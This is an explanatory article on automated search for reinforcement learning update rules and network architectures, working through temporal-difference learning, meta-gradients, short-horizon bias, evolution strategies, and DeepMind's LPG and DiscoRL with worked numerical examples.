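# Automated search for learning algorithms and neural network architectures, compared with research by human teams

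## What is being searched for, and how a search works

A neural network gets its abilities from training, in which a learning algorithm adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until the network does its task well. Before training begins, designers fix the network's architecture, which is the arrangement of its layers and operations. People have invented most learning algorithms and architectures, but an automated search can do part of this work. A program proposes a design, trains systems with it, measures how well they do, and uses the measurements to propose a better design. A search that produces a learning algorithm or an architecture, rather than a trained model for one task, is a meta-search.

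Much of the work on learning algorithms concerns reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. Google DeepMind produced two of the best-known results. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) introduced LPG, a learning rule obtained from toy problems, and *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) presented its successor, DiscoRL. Neural architecture search applies the same idea to network designs. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes learning an algorithm from data as an increasingly popular alternative to designing one by hand, and criticizes how little researchers had compared the different ways of doing it.

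### Reinforcement learning in a three-square corridor

A simple example is a game played in a corridor of three squares with an exit at each end. The player moves up or down one square at a time, and earns 1 point for leaving by the bottom exit and nothing for leaving by the top. The player is the agent, and the corridor with its rules is the environment. The agent's policy gives the probability of each move in each square. One game, from start to exit, is an episode.

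The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight down from the top square has a return of 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. The value function V assigns to each square the expected return of an agent that starts there and follows its policy.

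The agent has to estimate these values from play. It could wait until each game ends and average the returns, but a whole game contains a lot of chance, so the averages settle slowly. Temporal-difference learning corrects the estimate after every single move:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

The agent was in square s, received reward r and landed in s′. The bracket is the difference between the target r + γV(s′), which is what the agent now has reason to expect, and what it expected before the move. The step size α sets how much of that difference the agent corrects. The target includes V(s′), which is itself an estimate. Updating a prediction towards a target that depends partly on one's own later predictions is called bootstrapping. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that bootstrapping is attractive because it lets the agent learn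 from incomplete sequences of experience.

Another textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), follows an agent through this corridor with γ = 0.9 and α = 1. The agent uses Q-learning, a version of temporal-difference learning that keeps one value for each pair of square and move. All values start at zero. In the first game the agent wanders until it steps out at the bottom, and it learns only that "down" from the bottom square is worth 1. In the second game it steps from the middle square to the bottom one, and "down" from the middle becomes worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In the third, "down" from the top becomes worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The reward's effect on the values spreads back one square per game, and the agent needs no map. The method is weaker when a neural network replaces the table of values, because every update to the network also shifts its own training target, which can make learning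 unstable.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, raising the probability of moves that preceded a high return and lowering it for the others. These adjustments are noisy, because a good return may be due more to luck than to any particular move. Actor-critic methods reduce the noise by training two components together. The critic learns a value function, and the actor adjusts the policy according to how far the outcome exceeded or fell short of the critic's prediction.

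Three algorithms designed by people recur as points of comparison. DQN (deep Q-network) is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table, and became famous for outplaying people at various Atari games. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a policy-gradient method that restrains how far one update can move the policy. MuZero learns a model of its environment and uses that model to look several moves ahead before acting.

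### What a researcher can change

In the corridor example, γ = 0.9 and α = 1 are hyperparameters, settings that someone picks before training starts. The formula with the bracket is the update rule, the part of the algorithm that uses experience to change the agent's parameters. The table with one entry per square and move plays the role that an architecture plays in a larger system. A researcher can change any one of these without changing the others. Software has long tuned hyperparameters, so the more ambitious claims for meta-search concern update rules and architectures.

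Distinguishing an update rule from its hyperparameters matters for credit, since a new rule can look better than an old one merely because somebody tuned its step size more carefully. Hyperparameters can also disrupt the search itself. If the step size is relatively large in one environment and small in another, a rule used in both gets contradictory signals about how big its corrections should be. To keep their 2020 search stable, Oh and colleagues let a separate process choose the step size for each training environment while the search worked on the rule. Once the rule was finished, people still had to choose hyperparameters for new environments by hand, as they do for any existing algorithm.

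A related line of research, which goes by similar names, trains agents to adapt quickly to tasks resembling those they have already met. In RL², the standard example, a recurrent network (one with an internal memory) plays several episodes of an unfamiliar task and learns by updating that memory while its parameters stay fixed. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) classes this as few-shot learning, with a handful of episodes per task, and places LPG among the many-shot methods, where an agent may need thousands. According to the survey, RL² has trouble with tasks outside its training range. It also gives no separate rule that someone could apply to another network, since the learning procedure and the agent are the same object. Human inventors of algorithms have looked for general update rules, which should train a new agent of a different size in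 a different kind of environment. This is slower and harder than adapting an agent to similar tasks.

### Two nested loops

Both levels of a meta-search involve learning, one inside the other. The inner loop trains a system with the current design. The outer loop changes the design according to how well that training went. As in the 2020 work of Oh and colleagues, let η stand for the update rule and θ for the parameters of an agent, and write J(η) for the score of a rule:

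$$J(\eta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{E},\,\theta_0}\big[\,G(\theta_N)\,\big], \qquad \eta^* = \arg\max_{\eta} J(\eta)$$

The formula describes an experiment. An agent with random starting parameters θ₀ is placed in an environment ℰ drawn from a collection. The rule η updates the agent N times, changing its parameters from θ₀ to θ_N. G measures the result, which here is the expected return of the finished agent. J(η) is the average of G over many environments and starting points, and the best rule, η*, is the one with the highest J(η).

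The rule is scored only by how well the agents it trains play games, and that score may come thousands of updates after the decision that made the difference. Assigning credit is therefore much harder for the outer loop than for the agent in the corridor.

Architecture search has the same nested form. *Neural Architecture Search for Dense Prediction Tasks in Computer Vision* (2022) describes it in terms of loss, a measure of error. The inner loop finds the parameters that minimise a given architecture's loss on training data. The outer loop picks the architecture with the lowest loss on separate validation data. The validation data must be separate because a large enough network can do well on its training data by memorising it.

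### The parts of a search, and its cost

The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) divides a search into three parts, and the division applies equally well to searches for update rules. The search space is the set of designs the search can express. The search strategy decides which design to try next. Performance estimation gives each candidate a numerical score.

A human laboratory has all three parts of a search. Its search space is whatever its members can conceive and their software can run. They draw proposals from reading, argument and hunches, and evaluate them with experiments, usually running small ones before a large one. They can also enlarge the search space partway through, when a result makes them doubt how they had framed the problem, whereas the space for a meta-search is normally fixed beforehand and the search can find nothing outside it. Beck and colleagues point out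 that learning an algorithm moves human effort from designing the algorithm to building the training environments and choosing the form that the learned parts can take.

Evaluating candidates accounts for most of the cost of a search. Suppose a search considers 1,000 candidate rules. Success on one task is little evidence that a rule works generally, so the search uses each rule to train agents on 10 tasks. Results also depend on random starting parameters and exploratory moves, so the search repeats the training on each task with 3 seeds (runs with different random numbers). The total is 1,000 × 10 × 3 = 30,000 training runs.

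If a run takes one minute, a single processor finishes 30,000 runs in about three weeks. Runs on Atari games take much longer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) estimate that 5 runs on each of more than 50 games take over 1,000 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one day of work by one graphics processor. At roughly 4 GPU-days per run, 30,000 runs would occupy one processor for about 330 years. Newer hardware shortens each run, but the search still needs 30,000 of them. The computation used in practice varies widely. *From Federated Learning to Federated Neural Architecture Search* (2020) gives 22,400 GPU-days for an early architecture search on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and 27 for another search on the same images.

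A search can save compute through proxy evaluation, which judges a design by a less demanding test than its intended use. It can train small networks, set toy tasks or stop each run early. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a later survey, also mentions extrapolating the learning curve, which means training for a while and then predicting the final score from the progress so far. However, the search will favour designs that do well on the proxy, even if they do worse in the intended use. If every run stops after a thousand updates, a rule that learns fast and then stalls will beat a rule that starts slowly but would end higher.

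If the update rule is a smooth function of η, the outer loop can calculate the meta-gradient, the derivative of an agent's later performance with respect to the parameters of the rule that trained it. It can then keep a single rule instead of comparing 1,000 candidates, and repeatedly adjust η in the direction that would have improved the agents' performance. Calculating the meta-gradient means working backwards through the agent's updates, and storing them all takes a great deal of memory. Oh and colleagues (2020) therefore used a sliding window shorter than an agent's whole training, which brings back some of the bias toward short-term performance caused by stopping runs early. Gradients also require designs that vary smoothly, which is difficult for architectures because a layer is either present or absent.

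If a search tests 1,000 candidates with a few seeds each, the top scorer probably owes its rank to luck as well as good design. Agarwal and colleagues compared different runs of the same algorithm on a benchmark of 26 Atari games and found that its median score could differ by 20% even with 100 runs on each side. A search should therefore retest its winner with new runs that were not used to select it.

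### Testing a rule on new ground

A rule that works in new runs on the environments used to discover it may still suit only those environments. Researchers therefore separate meta-training, the phase in which the outer loop discovers the rule, from a test phase, in which they freeze the rule and use it to train new agents in held-out environments, which played no part in the discovery. The new agents do learn in these environments, often at length. A good result is stronger evidence that the rule generalizes when the held-out environments differ more from those used in meta-training. For example, an unseen Atari game is a harder test for a rule discovered in toy grids than for one discovered on other Atari games.

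Scores from different games need a common scale before they can be averaged. The usual one is the human-normalised score, (agent − random) / (human − random), which is 0 for random play and 1 for a reference human player. The raw DQN scores below come from *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018), and the last column gives the normalised score calculated from each.

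| Game | Random | Human | DQN | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 227.8 | 7,127.7 | 1,620.0 | 0.20 |
| Amidar | 5.8 | 1,719.5 | 978.0 | 0.57 |
| Assault | 222.4 | 742.0 | 4,280.4 | 7.81 |
| Asteroids | 719.1 | 47,388.7 | 1,364.5 | 0.01 |

DQN lost to the human player in three of the four games, but its high score on Assault raises its mean to 2.15, which wrongly suggests that it is twice as good as the human. The interquartile mean (IQM) drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Here it averages Alien and Amidar, giving 0.38. If DQN's normalised score on Assault alone doubled, the mean would rise to 4.10 and the IQM would not change. Real benchmarks have the same problem. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) prefers the IQM because agents find Breakout, Boxing and Krull easy, and their high scores on these games inflate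 the mean.

With four scores, the IQM equals the median, but the two differ over dozens of games and several seeds. Agarwal and colleagues recommended the IQM to the field because an agent could score zero on nearly half the games without changing the median, whereas the IQM would fall sharply. The IQM also needs fewer runs to detect a given improvement.

The IQM also has a weakness, because it does not penalize a rule for failing outright on a fifth of the games. Those failures may be the most informative results for a rule that is claimed to be general. Agarwal and colleagues suggest also reporting the optimality gap, which is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target such as 1.0. When they examined published Atari agents this way, newer algorithms had typically improved on average but seemed to do worse on the games where agents were still below human level.

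## Training an update rule by gradients: from meta-gradients to LPG

The outer loop can use the meta-gradient, computed with the chain rule, to improve an update rule much as ordinary training improves a network. Between 2018 and 2020, reinforcement learning researchers used meta-gradients, or a substitute for them, to learn two hyperparameters, then the loss function that trains a policy, and finally a whole update rule.

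### The chain rule through one update

Suppose an agent has a single parameter θ and its score is J(θ) = −(θ − 3)², which is highest at θ = 3. The agent starts at θ₀ = 0, where the slope of the score is −2(0 − 3) = 6. One step of gradient ascent with step size η takes it to θ₁ = 6η. The step size is the only part of this rule that the outer loop can change, and it affects the final score only by way of θ₁:

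$$\frac{dJ(\theta_1)}{d\eta} = \frac{dJ}{d\theta_1}\cdot\frac{d\theta_1}{d\eta} = -2(\theta_1-3)\times 6$$

At η = 0.1 the agent moves to 0.6. The slope of the score there is 4.8, and θ₁ moves by 6 for each unit of η, so the meta-gradient is 6 × 4.8 = 28.8. It is positive, so a larger step size would have been better. If the outer loop changes η by 0.01 times the meta-gradient, η rises to 0.388, and a fresh agent starting from 0 gets to 2.33 instead of 0.6. Another outer step gives η = 0.469. η settles at 0.5, where 6η = 3 and the agent reaches the best score in a single update.

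A second update complicates matters, because η now acts in two ways. It scales the second step directly, and it has already changed the place from which that step starts. If f is the change that one update makes to θ, the sensitivity of the parameter to η builds up as follows:

$$\frac{d\theta'}{d\eta} = \Big(1+\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}\Big)\frac{d\theta}{d\eta} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial\eta}$$

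At η = 0.1 the bracketed factor is 0.8, so the sensitivity after two updates is 0.8 × 6 + 4.8 = 9.6. The agent is then at 1.08, where the slope is 3.84, so the meta-gradient is 3.84 × 9.6 = 36.9. Leaving out the first update's contribution would give 18.4, half the correct value.

For a neural network, ∂f/∂θ is a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, which is far too large to compute in full. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, 2018) replaced it with a running total that fades over time. In the paper's Atari experiments, the total faded so fast that only the latest update counted. Xu and colleagues also had no formula for J, so they estimated its gradient by updating the agent on one batch of experience and measuring the new policy on another. If they had used the same batch for both, a value of η could have looked good merely because it suited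 the chance events in that batch.

### Short windows and their bias

Optimizing the rule over a complete training run would mean differentiating through thousands of updates. This takes a lot of memory, and the bracketed factors in the formula above multiply together across updates. If each factor is 0.8, the influence of the first update shrinks to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ after 100 more updates, and if each is 1.1, it grows nearly 14,000-fold. Researchers therefore cut training into windows of a few updates and score the rule at the end of each window.

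In the one-parameter example this does no harm, because the step size that is best for one update is also best for a hundred. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, found that the harm comes from the combination of noisy updates and a loss that is much steeper in some directions than in others. Most neural network training has both. Noise makes the parameters jitter along the steep directions, and a smaller learning rate reduces the jitter immediately, so the loss drops quickly. But progress along the shallow directions needs large steps kept up for a long time, so a short window captures the quick drop and misses this slower progress.

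The effect can be very large. On an artificial 1,000-dimensional problem, Wu and colleagues chose learning rates to minimise the loss one step ahead, and after 250 steps the loss was 63.86. With a schedule optimised for all 250 steps, it was 4.25. They also tuned the learning-rate schedule of a small network that classifies handwritten digits. A schedule tuned over 100 steps gave better results at first, but by step 20,000 its training loss was more than a thousand times that of a schedule tuned over the full training run. Making the look-ahead deterministic did not solve the problem, because the chosen learning rates became so large that training was unstable.

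These experiments adjusted learning rates and momentum in supervised learning, so the figures do not apply directly to learned rules in reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues expected whole learned algorithms to have the same problem, because an algorithm can contain a learning-rate schedule without an explicit learning-rate parameter. Goldie and colleagues also identify truncation as a source of bias in meta-gradient methods.

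### Evolution strategies

There is a way to improve a rule without differentiating through training at all. Make many copies of the rule, add random noise to the parameters of each, train agents with every copy, and move the rule towards the noise that went with high scores. This is the method of evolution strategies. If F(η) is the score at the end of training, then

$$\nabla_\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[F(\eta+\sigma\epsilon)\big]=\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[F(\eta+\sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\big],\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

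where ε is the noise and σ sets its size.

In the earlier example, with η = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, the mirrored pair ε = +1 and ε = −1 gives step sizes of 0.2 and 0. The scores after one update are −3.24 and −9. Multiplying each score by its noise and averaging gives (−3.24 + 9)/2 = 2.88, and dividing by σ gives 28.8, the same as the chain rule. The match is exact only because the score is quadratic. In general the method gives a noisy estimate, and it takes many copies to average the noise away.

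In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Salimans, Ho and colleagues used the method to train policies directly. It needs only a final score from each run, so the length of the run does not affect the calculation, and the processors have to exchange only single numbers. Salimans and colleagues ran it on up to 1,440 processors. But it needed between three and ten times as much data as A3C, an actor-critic method, to match A3C's results on most Atari games. Theory also suggests that the number of steps can grow in proportion to the number of parameters, though this matters less for an update rule, which is usually much smaller than the agents it trains. Goldie and colleagues cite 2024 work by Jackson and others in which evolution often found better algorithms than meta-gradients did.

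### From two hyperparameters to a loss function

Xu and colleagues learned the discount factor γ and the bootstrapping parameter λ while the agent was playing. At λ = 0 the target relies on the value estimate for the next step, and at λ = 1 it relies on the rewards that followed. They added this method to IMPALA, an actor-critic system that runs many copies of a game in parallel, and trained it on 57 Atari games for 200 million frames each. The table gives median human-normalised scores. "Human starts" begin each test game from a position taken from human play, and "no-op starts" begin it after some idle moves, as in training.

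| Agent | Human starts | No-op starts |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA with its published γ = 0.99 | 144.4% | 191.8% |
| IMPALA with γ = 0.995, tuned by hand | 211.9% | 257.1% |
| IMPALA with γ and λ learned during play | 292.9% | 287.6% |

Much of the improvement came from a person changing the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.995. On no-op starts, hand-tuning added 65 points and the meta-gradient another 31. The outer loop also still needs a fixed, hand-picked discount factor to judge the agent's results. The scores in the last row were obtained with this set to 0.995, and with 0.99 they fall to 221.6% and 242.6%. Because the agent's old value estimates become wrong whenever γ changes, Xu and colleagues also fed the current γ and λ to the network as inputs. When they learned γ without these inputs, the median on human starts was 183%, below hand-tuned IMPALA.

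The numbers learned this way are specific to one agent in one game. A reusable discovery must be able to train a new agent from scratch, and a loss function can do that. A policy improves by following the gradient of a loss, such as PPO's, which is a formula that people wrote. *Evolved Policy Gradients* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2018) replaced the formula with a neural network that computes a loss from the agent's recent experience. The inner loop trained a policy on this loss, and the outer loop improved the loss by evolution strategies, using the return at the end of training. For the first 500 of the search's 5,000 rounds, the agents trained on a mixture of the new loss and an existing human-designed one, such as PPO's, whose share shrank to zero.

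The tasks were simulated robots with randomised bodies, physics or goals, and the evolved loss trained agents faster and to higher returns than PPO did. On several of these tasks it did so without rewards at test time, because the agent's observations, which the loss took as input, contained enough information to identify what the task required. But a loss that depends on a particular robot's observations has no obvious use in a different kind of environment. The survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the method as effective only for a small family of tasks at a time. Within such a family it did generalise somewhat. Houthooft and colleagues evolved one loss on a four-legged robot whose goals always lay to its right, and the loss then trained new robots to reach goals on the left, whereas an RL² agent kept walking the wrong way. Training collapsed when it ran past the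 length used in the search, but they fixed this by starting each of the search's agents from a policy trained in an earlier round.

The search was expensive. With 256 training runs in each of 5,000 rounds, it took 1.28 million runs, and at the 8,192 steps per run used for one hopping robot that comes to about 10 billion steps. Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2019), in *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning using Learned Objectives*, went back to gradients to save data. Their method, MetaGenRL, trains a critic Q in the ordinary temporal-difference way and uses it to judge the learned loss L:

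$$\nabla_\eta\, Q\big(s,\pi_{\theta'}(s)\big),\qquad \theta' = \theta-\nabla_\theta L_\eta$$

This has the same structure as the one-parameter example, with the critic's estimate in place of J. The policy takes one step on the learned loss, the critic estimates how good the new policy's action is, and the chain rule gives the gradient of that estimate with respect to η. The loss can therefore improve before any agent finishes training. Twenty agents with 600,000 steps each, 12 million in total, were enough to train the loss.

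MetaGenRL's loss does not receive the environment's observations, so it can train agents with quite different bodies. After meta-training on a lunar lander and a running cheetah, it trained a one-legged hopper to an average return of 2,363. PPO reached 1,894 and the best human-designed method in the comparison reached 2,718, while RL² scored 5 and the evolved loss 8. The evolved loss's score reflects limited compute more than the quality of the method, because Kirsch and colleagues gave evolution 1 billion steps, about a tenth of what the hopping experiment above implies. Transfer was uneven. A loss learned on the cheetah and the hopper scored 18 on the lander, far below PPO's 187.

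Kirsch and colleagues also tested longer windows. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) says that most work that tunes an agent during its lifetime differentiates through a single update, but it also cites results in which several updates worked better. For MetaGenRL, three updates made results more variable and five made them worse, possibly because the gradients become less reliable as the policy moves further from where it started. A longer window therefore reduces one kind of error but increases another. When the researchers withheld the critic's value estimates from the loss, new agents made no meaningful progress. The learned part of MetaGenRL thus depended on a value function, which people had invented and still trained with a human-designed rule.

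### How LPG works

LPG (Learned Policy Gradient) removes that dependence. Oh and colleagues wanted the search to discover both what an agent should predict and how to use the predictions. In each state s, an agent trained by LPG outputs its policy π(a|s) and a vector y(s) of 30 numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. These numbers have no predefined meaning.

The agent plays for 20 steps, and LPG then receives six inputs for each step t:

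$$x_t=\big[\,r_t,\;d_t,\;\gamma,\;\pi(a_t|s_t),\;y(s_t),\;y(s_{t+1})\,\big]$$

These are the reward, a flag that marks the end of an episode, the discount factor, the probability the agent assigned to the action it took, and its predictions before and after the move. LPG itself is a 256-unit LSTM, a recurrent network whose memory can hold information over many steps. It reads the 20 steps backwards because how good an action was depends on what came after it. If an agent walks down the three-square corridor and out at the bottom, the LSTM starts with the last move and its reward of 1, and can carry that information back to the two earlier moves, which earned nothing. It resets its memory between episodes.

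For each step the LSTM produces two targets. The number π̂ sets how strongly to raise or lower the probability of the action taken, and the vector ŷ is what the agent should have predicted. The agent then changes its parameters in this direction:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\,\hat\pi\;-\;\alpha_y\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat y\big)\big]$$

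The first term makes the action more likely when π̂ is positive and less likely when it is negative. The second term pulls the prediction towards its target, with a strength set by α_y; D_KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. An actor-critic method has much the same form, with the critic's prediction error in place of π̂ and a bootstrapped value in place of ŷ. People therefore chose the form of the update, and the search found how to compute the targets π̂ and ŷ.

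At the start of the search, y is meaningless and has no effect on behaviour. It becomes useful only if the LSTM learns to store information in the agent's predictions through ŷ and retrieve it later from y(s_{t+1}). Training strongly favours this because episodes in the training environments can last 2,000 steps, but the LSTM processes only 20 at a time. The predictions are its only source of information about rewards beyond those 20 steps.

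None of the six inputs describes what is on the screen or which action the agent chose. The same LSTM can therefore train an agent that looks up its moves in a table and an agent that plays Atari from pixels, and it cannot memorise features of particular environments. However, Kirsch and colleagues, whose loss was restricted in the same way, suggested that access to the environment might allow more complicated algorithms, such as ones driven by curiosity.

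### Training LPG

Oh and colleagues built 15 small environments, five of each of three kinds. In the first kind, the agent moves around a grid and collects objects worth +1 or −1 from fixed places. The second kind is also a grid, but the objects move, so the agent needs a neural network instead of a table. The third kind is a chain of up to 50 steps. The agent chooses between two actions at each step, but only the first choice determines whether the episode ends with +1 or −1. Some chains add random rewards along the way, and one adds 20 irrelevant random bits to every observation.

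The search trained 960 agents in parallel, each with its own environment. After every five updates, it calculated how η had affected the return and averaged the results over all the agents. Each update used 1,280 steps of play, so each calculation covered only five of the roughly 2,300 updates in an agent's 3-million-step lifetime in a fixed grid. The outer loop also relied on human inventions. It estimated the meta-gradient with A2C (advantage actor-critic), a standard method, and used a value function to reduce noise, although LPG itself never had access to that function. The search took about 10 billion steps and 24 hours on 16 cores of Google's TPU-v2 chips.

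It was also fragile, so Oh and colleagues added four terms to the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,G+\beta_0 H_\pi+\beta_1 H_y-\beta_2\,\hat\pi^2-\beta_3\,\|\hat y\|^2\,\big]$$

G is the return of the updated agent, and H_π and H_y are the entropies of its policy and its predictions. Entropy is high when a distribution is spread out, so these two terms favour rules that keep agents from becoming too certain of their actions or predictions. The last two terms discourage large targets, which would cause large updates.

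A bandit, an algorithm that chooses repeatedly among options and drifts towards those that have paid off, set each agent's learning rate and α_y. It picked a setting α with a probability that depended on how well that setting had done in the same environment:

$$p_\alpha\propto e^{\,m_\alpha/\tau},\qquad m_\alpha=R_\alpha+\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{N_\alpha}}$$

Here R_α is the setting's average final return over the last 10 lifetimes, N_α is the number of lifetimes that have used it, and ρ and τ are constants. The term with N_α makes little-used settings more likely to be chosen. With τ = 0.1, as in the experiments, a setting whose average return is 0.1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen, other things being equal. The bandit chose among learning rates of 20 to 80 for most of the chains and 0.0005 to 0.005 for the grids with moving objects, so no single value could have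 worked in all 15 environments. The search performed worse, and was often very unstable, without the bandit, without the penalty on large targets or without the entropy term for y.

### What LPG learned

Agents trained by LPG did better than agents trained by A2C on most of the 15 training environments. The search thus produced a rule that beat the human-designed method used in its own outer loop, though only on the problems for which it had optimised the rule. Oh and colleagues also built LPG-V, which learns π̂ in the same way but uses an ordinary value function trained by temporal-difference learning. LPG-V was easier to train and stayed stable without the extra terms, but it performed much worse than LPG and not clearly better than A2C. This comparison is the best evidence that learning what to predict was worth the added difficulty in training.

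The predictions resembled values. When the researchers froze an agent's policy in a grid world and let LPG update only y, some of the 30 numbers became large near the rewarding objects, and the high numbers then spread to neighbouring squares, as true values do. Next they trained a small network to estimate the true values from y and tested it on 10 new grids. With the discount factor of 0.995 used to produce y, its estimates were almost as accurate as those from temporal-difference learning. They also remained accurate for discount factors down to 0.9, where estimates based on a single temporal-difference value were poor. The comparison at these lower discount factors favoured y, because it has 30 numbers to hold information about near and distant rewards, while an ordinary value function has one.

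Unlike tabular temporal-difference learning, LPG has no proof of convergence, and its predictions could in principle cycle or diverge. But in tests averaged over 128 grids, predictions from two different random starting points ended up almost identical.

### From toy grids to Atari

Oh and colleagues then froze the rule and used it to train new agents on 57 Atari games, with three runs per game. By the end of training, the agents scored above the human reference on 14 games. As of 2020, no one else had transferred a complete update rule from toy problems to a benchmark this difficult. LPG performed worse than A2C overall but better on a few games, such as Tutankham. It learned slowly on Breakout and stayed at a mediocre policy on Yars' Revenge.

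Only 55 of the Atari games were held out, because the researchers used results on the other two, Breakout and Boxing, to choose the best version of the rule and its hyperparameters. For Atari they also subtracted a learned baseline from π̂, a common human-designed method for reducing noise, and they report that it helped slightly. Neither step comes close to explaining how a rule found in small grids and chains could train agents to play 14 video games at above human level.

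LPG beat the human reference on more games as the search used more of the toy environments, and the delayed-reward chains helped especially. Because the environments differed in kind, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from having more of them and how much from having the right ones. Oh and colleagues took the trend as a sign that a larger set might yield a general-purpose algorithm. Later work followed this up with curricula for LPG, a version of LPG that accounts for elapsed training time, and DiscoRL.

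## DiscoRL: a learned rule that beat hand-designed ones on Atari

LPG's results on Atari improved as its search included more toy environments. The search for its successor, DiscoRL, used much harder environments, and the first rule it produced, Disco57, was discovered on the Atari games themselves. In a 2025 article in *Nature*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that Disco57 outscored every published human-designed rule on the 57-game Atari benchmark. Their second rule, Disco103, came from a search over 103 environments: the Atari games, the 16 ProcGen games and the 30 DMLab-30 tasks.

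DiscoRL follows the same basic plan as LPG. A recurrent network, called the meta-network, processes a short stretch of an agent's play and returns targets. The agent moves its outputs towards the targets, and the outer loop uses meta-gradients to improve the meta-network. Compared with LPG, the agent predicts more quantities, the meta-network has a longer memory, and the outer loop optimizes over a longer horizon.

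### The agent's five outputs

In each state s, the agent produces a policy and four kinds of prediction.

| Output | What it is | Source of its target |
|---|---|---|
| π(s) | The policy | The meta-network |
| y(s) | A vector about the current state, with no predefined meaning | The meta-network |
| z(s, a) | A vector for each possible action, with no predefined meaning | The meta-network |
| q(s, a) | The expected return after taking action a | Retrace, a human-designed algorithm |
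| p(s, a) | A prediction of the agent's own policy one step later | The agent's policy at that next step |

The search has to find a use for the vectors y and z, as it did for LPG's 30 numbers. In the released rule, y has 600 numbers. There are two vectors because many concepts in reinforcement learning have one form for states and another for actions taken in those states. In the three-square corridor, V(s) rates a square and Q(s, a) rates a move from that square. With y for the first kind of information and z for the second, the search could rediscover value functions or find something else.

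The meanings of q and p are fixed. The team included them so the search could focus on information that ordinary values do not supply.

Retrace, which dates from 2016, computes the target for q. It is designed for agents that learn from stored experience, as DiscoRL's do. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, repeated the discovery procedure on a small scale and mixed 86 stored stretches of play with every 10 fresh ones. Earlier versions of the agent produced the stored play, so the outcomes partly reflect moves that the agent would no longer make. Retrace adds up the temporal-difference errors δ along the stored play but gives less weight to whatever follows an outdated move:

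$$\hat q_t=q(s_t,a_t)+\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k\,(c_{t+1}\cdots c_{t+k})\,\delta_{t+k},\qquad c_i=\lambda\min\Big(1,\frac{\pi(a_i|s_i)}{\mu(a_i|s_i)}\Big)$$

Here π is the current policy, μ is the policy that produced the stored play, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. If λ = 1, and μ gave a move probability 0.5 while π gives it 0.1, everything from that move onwards gets a fifth of its usual weight.

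The agent outputs q as a probability distribution rather than a single number. Luo (2026) examined the released Disco103 rule in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* and describes the distribution as covering 601 points, one unit apart, from −300 to 300. The points lie on a compressed scale, which for positive returns is f(x) = √(x + 1) − 1 + 0.001x. A return of 100 becomes 9.15 on this scale, so the target puts a weight of 0.85 on the point 9 and 0.15 on the point 10. The compression lets the points cover returns up to about 58,700, which matters in a benchmark where one game awards single points and another awards thousands.

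### How the agent uses the targets

The meta-network processes the stretch of play backwards with a 256-unit LSTM, as LPG does. Its inputs include the agent's outputs, the rewards and the ends of episodes. *disco-103*, Asystemoffields's translation of the released rule into another programming framework, also lists advantages among the inputs. An advantage measures how much better an action is than the agent's average expectation, so the learned rule directly uses human-designed value estimates. The meta-network has 754,778 parameters and no direct access to the screen. It applies the same weights to each action, so it can train agents with different numbers of actions.

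The agent then minimises a loss that adds up the distances between its outputs and their targets:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[D(\hat\pi,\pi_\theta)+D(\hat y,y_\theta)+D(\hat z,z_\theta)+D(\hat q,q_\theta)+D(\hat p,p_\theta)\big]$$

D is the KL divergence, which LPG also used for its predictions. Suppose the agent in the middle square gives "up" and "down" a probability of 0.5 each, and the meta-network returns targets of 0.2 and 0.8. The agent's network computes its probabilities from unbounded scores called logits. The slope of this loss with respect to each logit is the agent's probability minus the target, which is 0.3 for "up" and −0.3 for "down", so gradient descent lowers the logit for "up" and raises the one for "down". If the target equalled the agent's output, the policy term would change nothing.

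LPG returned one number for the move the agent had taken, while DiscoRL returns a target probability for every available move.

### Why targets are more expressive than a loss

DiscoRL's meta-network outputs targets for the agent rather than a single number to minimise, which is what the learned losses of 2018 and 2019 produced. The team argues that targets allow a strictly larger set of rules. Temporal-difference learning, for example, can be written with targets but not as the minimisation of a single loss.

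When an agent follows the slope of a single loss L, any two predictions V₁ and V₂ must affect each other's updates equally, because both effects equal −∂²L/∂V₁∂V₂. Temporal-difference learning breaks this symmetry. In the corridor, the middle square's value affects the top square's update, with a factor of γ = 0.9, but the top square's value doesn't affect the middle square's update, so no loss has a slope that produces these updates.

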